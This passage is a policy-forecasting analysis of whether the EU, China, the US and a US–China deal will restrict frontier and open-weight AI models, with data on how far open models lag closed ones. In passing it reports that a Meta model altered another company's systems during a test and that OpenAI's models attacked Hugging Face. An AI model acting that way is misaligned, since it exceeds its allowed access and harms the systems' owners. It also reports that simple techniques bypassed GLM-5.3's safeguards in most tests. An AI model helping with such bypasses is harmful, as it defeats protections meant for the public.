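The AI Act gives the European Commission enforcement powers from August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission will use them. The main argument for expecting early action is that the Commission can demand documents or evaluate a model without a new vote. LEAP's 50 percent forecast does not include a separate figure for the EU.

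The Commission's record under its other digital laws suggests a slower pace. The largest technology companies had to comply with the Digital Markets Act from March 2024, and the Commission issued the first fines, against Apple and Meta, about 13 months later, in April 2025. The Digital Services Act applied to the largest platforms from August 2023, and the first fine, against X, came about 27 months later, in December 2025. Counted from August 2026, the same gaps suggest a first fine for a frontier developer between September 2027 and November 2028. Two cases are too few for a reliable base rate, and the AI Office is newer than the teams that handled those laws.

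A restriction could come sooner than a fine if a model looked dangerous. In April 2024 the Commission threatened to suspend a rewards programme in the app TikTok Lite, and TikTok itself withdrew the programme within two days. A frontier developer under the same pressure might well do the same. A question about whether the Commission *restricts* a model would then resolve as No even though the Commission had got what it wanted, which is the same problem as with GPT-5.6.

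Before August 2026, the Commission could propose moving a date that had not yet arrived. A delay now would mean suspending rules in force, which requires a new law from the Parliament and the member states. The easier way to be lenient with developers is to open no cases. Forecasters who expect pressure from Washington or European companies to soften the Act can track whether the Commission opens cases, which a question about formal postponement would not measure.

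### China

China already requires approval for AI models in a sense, which complicates any forecast of whether it will "start to require approval". Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, mostly to control the services' political content. It is uncertain whether Beijing will add tests for dangers such as hacking or loss of human control, and whether it will stop a model because of them.

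China's regulators can add a test to their existing approval process without a new statute, and Chinese models are now close enough to the frontier to pose real dangers. But China's leaders also want companies to adopt AI quickly, and a strict test would slow down the developers they are counting on to catch up with the United States. China therefore seems likely to write new testing rules but unlikely to block a release.

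LEAP's question leaves out China, and the Council on Foreign Relations rates global coherence, so neither provides a usable probability here. A good question would also be hard to write, because if officials privately told a company to hold back a model, outsiders might see only a late launch. The safest questions are about published texts, such as whether the Cyberspace Administration of China will issue a binding rule by the end of 2028 that names loss of control as a risk to test for.

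### A US–China agreement

The 16 percent that Metaculus users gave in October 2025 matches the 2023 workshop's figure for a narrower event, a treaty on transparency over large training runs by 2030. The match is not evidence that either forecast is right. The figure had not changed in two and a half years, even though AI progressed much faster than most people expected.

The definition of an agreement matters more here than for any of the domestic questions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement had no means of enforcement, but a loosely worded question could count a similar statement as an agreement. A treaty in the American legal sense needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An executive agreement, which a president can make alone and a successor can drop, falls between the two.

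The argument for a higher probability is that both governments would have reason to fear a rival's self-improving AI, and that Trump could sign an executive agreement without congressional approval. A serious accident would strengthen this argument. The argument for a lower probability is that each side would want to verify that the other wasn't secretly training a larger model, but neither is keen to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Distrust has also grown in Washington, where members of both parties spent the first week of December questioning Nvidia's chief executive about chips that had reached China.

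Sixteen percent looks low for a joint statement on AI risk by 2030, because the two countries have already issued one, but it looks high for a binding agreement that limits frontier training and includes inspections.

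## What is forecast for open-weight models

Forecasts for closed models don't apply to open ones. The June directive took Fable 5 offline, but no order can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Many of the strongest open models also come from companies that US agencies can't give orders to. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key open-weight releases between February and August 2026, all from the Chinese companies Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot.

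A question such as "Will governments ban open-weight models?" mixes up four different acts:

| Act | Law in early December 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on American developers releasing weights | No general limit | A federal licensing law, or another Commerce letter |
| US limits on using or hosting Chinese models | No general ban for businesses | A defence bill, a procurement bill or a Commerce ban |
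| Chinese limits on releasing weights | No published ban | New export controls |
| EU duties for open models | Lighter paperwork, except for the most powerful models | Enforcement by the Commission |

### The law on each act

US export rules generally don't cover software and technology that are already published. To stop an American company from publishing weights, Commerce would therefore have to act before release, perhaps by sending another letter under the same doubtful authority. A permanent licensing scheme would also invite a free-speech lawsuit. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections either way.

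Posting weights for anyone to download is a release in any ordinary sense, so the approval and testing rules in the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would cover open models unless the bills exempt them. Forecasters should check the bills' definitions. Hashim and colleagues find blocking power in both bills and in the FRONTIER Act, but that power is much less useful once the weights are public.

Under California's SB 53, giving others a model to copy or modify counts as deployment, so a frontier developer must publish the same safety information whether it sells access to the model or releases the weights. None of the three state frontier AI laws forbids publishing weights.

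American businesses are allowed to use and host Chinese models. Adding a lab to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, would not change this, because the list restricts exports *to* a company, not downloads from it. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 and has kept publishing models that Americans use. News reports often wrongly treat the list as a way to end American use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), for example, describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to a lab's technology. To ban the models, Commerce would more likely use its separate power over technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

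Congress is considering narrower limits. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that were pending in mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or "derivative models" that others make from them. Section 1651 has better prospects because it is part of a bill that Congress passes every year, while the FIREWALL Act will expire with this Congress on 3 January unless it passes first.

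China's security assessments apply to services offered to the Chinese public, not to weights that foreigners download. But the Chinese government keeps a list of technologies that cannot be exported without its permission. It added recommendation algorithms to that list in 2020, while the US government was pressing for a sale of TikTok, so it could probably add model weights without a new statute.

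The EU's AI Act excuses free and open-source models from some documentation duties, though their providers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. A common approximation is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Beam, a model that the American start-up Reflection AI released in October, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each query, according to Zhou. By this formula, it would reach the threshold only after training on about 72 trillion tokens (word fragments), twice the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models. The formula leaves out some later training, and the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities. Still, an efficient open model could come close to the frontier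 without triggering the presumption.

### From monitoring to exemption

In 2023 Joe Biden asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), responded in July 2024. NTIA considered restrictions as strict as requiring government approval before a release. Supporters argued that restrictions could make biological weapons harder to build and keep hostile countries from building on American models, but NTIA warned that they could also slow safety research and push investment and talent abroad. It advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict weights immediately, as the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* summarises. This advice left open the possibility of restricting them later.

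Consistent with that advice, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further. It let developers decide whether to release weights, and told agencies to support open models partly because they could become global standards.

Chinese progress strained this policy in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List by mid-June, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of large-scale covert distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent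 said that sanctions and listings would be "on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, took these statements as a coordinated signal that the government would act.

Less than two weeks later, the administration took the opposite approach. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported on 4 August that the new voluntary testing framework exempted American open models. Chinese open models were also exempt, according to a Bloomberg story retold in 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). The same article says that 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, had signed a letter against early limits on open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory review of both open and closed models.

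Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concluded in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". That is too final, since bills were still pending in October. But the administration's next move did not target weights either. On 16 November, Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

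### How soon an open equal follows

The value of restricting a closed model depends on how soon people can download one that is just as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

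Raschka's figure grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. The gap at release is more useful to a government because it measures the time between a closed model's launch and the release of an open model that matches it. That gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

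Other measures put open-weight models further behind. Epoch AI has a general index, and Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) used an index of hacking ability.

| Measure | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General score, best open model, 3 December | 93 days | Raschka |
| General score, best American open model, 3 December | 177 days | Raschka |
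| General score, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking ability | 6–7 months | Barry |

The hacking figure matters most for policy because hacking was the capability that alarmed officials in 2026. The estimates of the general gaps may be too low. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, possibly because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen.

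If a restriction does not itself slow down open developers, then:

Time gained = the length of the restriction or the time until an open equal appears, whichever is shorter

The 18-day directive against Fable 5 could therefore gain at most 18 days. Fable 5 launched on 9 June, and by 4 November, 148 days later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher general score. If Commerce had kept the directive in force, from then on it would mostly have stopped Anthropic from selling something that a competitor was giving away, except in areas such as hacking where open models lag further behind.

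If a closed model's hacking skills prompted Congress to pass a law, and the law took 17 months, as the Oil Pollution Act did, an equally capable open-weight model would already have been out for 10 or 11 months when the law passed. Officials who want to restrict a capability before it spreads have to act when the first closed model shows it, or write the law before any model does.

The formula would underestimate the time gained if open developers depend on distillation, because they can't distill a model they can't access. The best test so far is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected partners. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had similarly strong hacking abilities about five months later. Withholding Mythos did not keep the capability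 scarce for long, though Zhipu might have learned from other closed models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but government evaluators at CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

A few months can still be useful. Anthropic's partners used theirs to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw is not enough if users get the repair late. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from repairs that were public but not yet in users' browsers.

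Raschka's numbers also show that the US government could achieve little by restricting only American developers. The best open model is Chinese, so stopping every American release would leave the 93-day gap unchanged. If only the American open models existed, the gap would be 177 days. The Chinese government therefore has more influence than the US government over how soon people can download models with frontier capabilities.

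### The arguments and what they predict

The security case for restricting open-weight models is that a developer can't withdraw them or stop people who have the weights from removing the safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. If this argument drives policy, restrictions should come soon after a serious attack that investigators trace to an open model. The best-known incidents of summer 2026 involved closed models, so this prediction remains largely untested.

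Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the competition case, arguing that restrictions at home would hand the market for open models to other countries. Open models also help defenders. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards got in the way. It used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead, according to Uren. If Washington accepts this case, it is likely to exempt open models, fund American ones and aim limits only at China, which is close to what it has done since 2025.

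The review framework might even encourage companies to publish weights, because doing so exempts a model from government testing, and a model can't be recalled once its weights are public. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would make that version exempt.

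Opponents of a ban also call it unenforceable, since attackers abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns even though some criminals still get them, and that US law can reach the websites and cloud companies that distribute and run models. The comparison with guns is weak because nobody can copy a gun for free, but the point about hosts is much stronger. A ban on hosting would keep most businesses from using a model, though it wouldn't stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The enforceability argument therefore implies that governments will limit chips, hosting and their own purchases. November's chip rule and the Senate's defence bill both fit this forecast.

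### Forecasts so far and for 2027

The forecasts on record don't give separate probabilities for open and closed models. The LEAP panel put the chance of a release restriction by 2030 at 50 percent. An order that stopped Meta from publishing weights would count as such a restriction, but an order that stopped Amazon from hosting a Chinese model already in circulation would not.

Earlier forecasters mostly expected controls that either were never introduced or excluded open-weight models. CEPA, a think tank, reported during Biden's presidency that officials seemed likely to base export controls on a model's computing power. Uren made two predictions on 24 July 2026.

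| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| CEPA: export controls based on models' computing power | A January 2025 rule did this for closed models, exempted open ones and was gone by May |
| RAND's crowd, May 2025: 55% chance of new controls on chips, cloud access or weights that year | None by the deadline; a rule on remote access to chips came ten and a half months later |
| Uren: new Entity List designations of Chinese technology companies seem "certain" | None over distillation by mid-October |
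| Uren: the run of highly capable open releases is probably ending | Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November and Amazon's Ergo in December |

Uren didn't give a deadline, so neither forecast has failed yet. Even if "certain" meant a 95 percent chance of a listing within six months, there would still be a 26 percent chance of no listing by mid-October, assuming a constant hazard rate. Uren also argued against an outright ban on foreign open models, so wishful thinking doesn't explain the forecast.

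Assumptions about China went out of date quickly. In the 2023 Metaculus workshop's scenario of a global pause, China was at least five years behind the best language models and had not matched even GPT-4. The scenario was not a forecast, but proposals from that time often assumed that a few Western companies and governments could control the frontier.

The most likely of the four acts in 2027 is a limit on the US government's own use of Chinese models. Assuming the defence bill has a 95 percent chance of becoming law and Section 1651 has a 70 percent chance of staying in it, the chance of both is about 67 percent. A ban on private use is much less likely, because American companies rely on these models and the administration has already backed away from a milder step. A summit that goes badly or an attack that uses a Chinese model could quickly make a ban more likely.

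A federal law requiring American developers to get approval before publishing weights is the least likely measure. The illustrative 4.5 percent estimate for a licensing law by January 2029 is an upper limit on its probability, since some versions of a licensing law would exempt open models. The Commerce Department could act faster by sending a letter, but it would have to know about a dangerous model before the weights went online.

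Chinese limits are harder to predict. According to Uren, Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions in July, and it has obvious reasons to worry about anonymous users running powerful hacking tools. But Chinese developers publish weights partly to win foreign users. Private pressure from Beijing may leave no public trace, so forecasters should use one question for whether the export catalogue names model weights and another for whether Moonshot's or Zhipu's next flagship model is downloadable.

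In Europe, a formal request for information about an open model seems more likely in 2027 than an order to withdraw the model. The Commission can make the request without working out how a company would withdraw a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.
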